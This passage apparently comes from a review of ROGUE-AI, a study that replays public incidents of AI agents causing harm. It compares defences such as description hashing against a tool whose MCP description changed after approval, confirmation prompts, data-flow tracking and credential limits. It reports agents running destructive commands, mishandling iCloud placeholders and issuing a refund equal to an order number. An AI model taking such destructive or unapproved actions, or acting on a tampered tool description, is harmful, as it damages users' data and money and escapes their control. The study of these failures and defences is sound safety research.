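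Checking a tool's description, rather than only its name, can prevent much more harm. In one incident, an MCP tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. When approval depended on the tool's name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. When the software compared a hash (a short fingerprint) of the description before each call, none of 16 did.

Confirmation's perfect result depends on a simulated user who approved only what the task required. In Anthropic's experiment, however, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. The defences also ran on different replications, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them.

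GPT-5.6-luna was the only one of the five models to complete a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without a defence (94 of 234, or 40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that it waited at the prompt or that the user refused a step the task needed. With data-flow tracking, it completed 18 of 27 (67%). The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without, though again on different sets of replications.

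The comparison can't isolate the effect of narrower permissions, because the category of tool checks combines reduced credentials with lists of allowed actions and spending limits. The harm measure is also yes or no, so a session could still count as harmful even if a reduced credential cut the loss from 1,206 records to one.

### How well the rebuilds represent real products

Almost all the sessions ran in ROGUE-AI's own simple harness. As a check, ROGUE-AI also ran ten of the destructive incidents in two finished products with approval prompts switched off. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI ran on GPT-5.6-sol. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all six harmful sessions came from the incident with the iCloud placeholders.

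That 10% is well below the overall rates for these models, but the products' own protections don't explain the difference. In ROGUE-AI's harness, the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same ten incidents. The check suggests the simple harness was adequate for these cases, but it gives no information about email, payments or groups of agents.

Newer models may also do better. In 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set. It also avoided the mistake with the iCloud placeholders. The comparison leaves out the other 45 replications, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a set-up error. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the rates are somewhat out of date.

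Twelve replications never reproduced the reported incident with any model. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. A failed replication therefore doesn't show that a report is false. Incident reports often leave out context. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents and evaluations and finds that nine reports don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the permitted limits.

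Public reports are also a selective sample. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, actual harm occurred in 24% of the cases in which a generative AI system acted. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises this to 40%. The mix of incidents in ROGUE-AI is probably just as sensitive to who publishes reports and where researchers look for them.

### Other ways to replay a failure

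Some methods test the software around the model rather than the model's decision. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays recorded runs with new code at chosen points. In one of its six examples, an agent uses an order number as the refund amount, which would mean paying €4,417 for order 4417. The replay confirms that a limit on refunds blocks the call. But the model's output is simulated, so the test can't show whether a current model would make the same mistake.

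When a session is restarted halfway through, the restored copies can match each other and still differ from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a test, run without a language model, that saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored several copies of each. The copies behaved identically to each other but differed from the original run in 9 states, or in 20 when tools failed more often, because the saved states left out the position in a sequence of random numbers. ROGUE-AI's main comparison avoids this problem by starting every session from the beginning.

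Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should change that element and run the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for single steps, though its validation used artificial examples with known causes. ROGUE-AI applies this principle to public incidents, but without access to the companies' logs.

Investigators with such access can examine what the original agent saw. Anthropic has agreed to let METR study transcripts and interview employees about incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.
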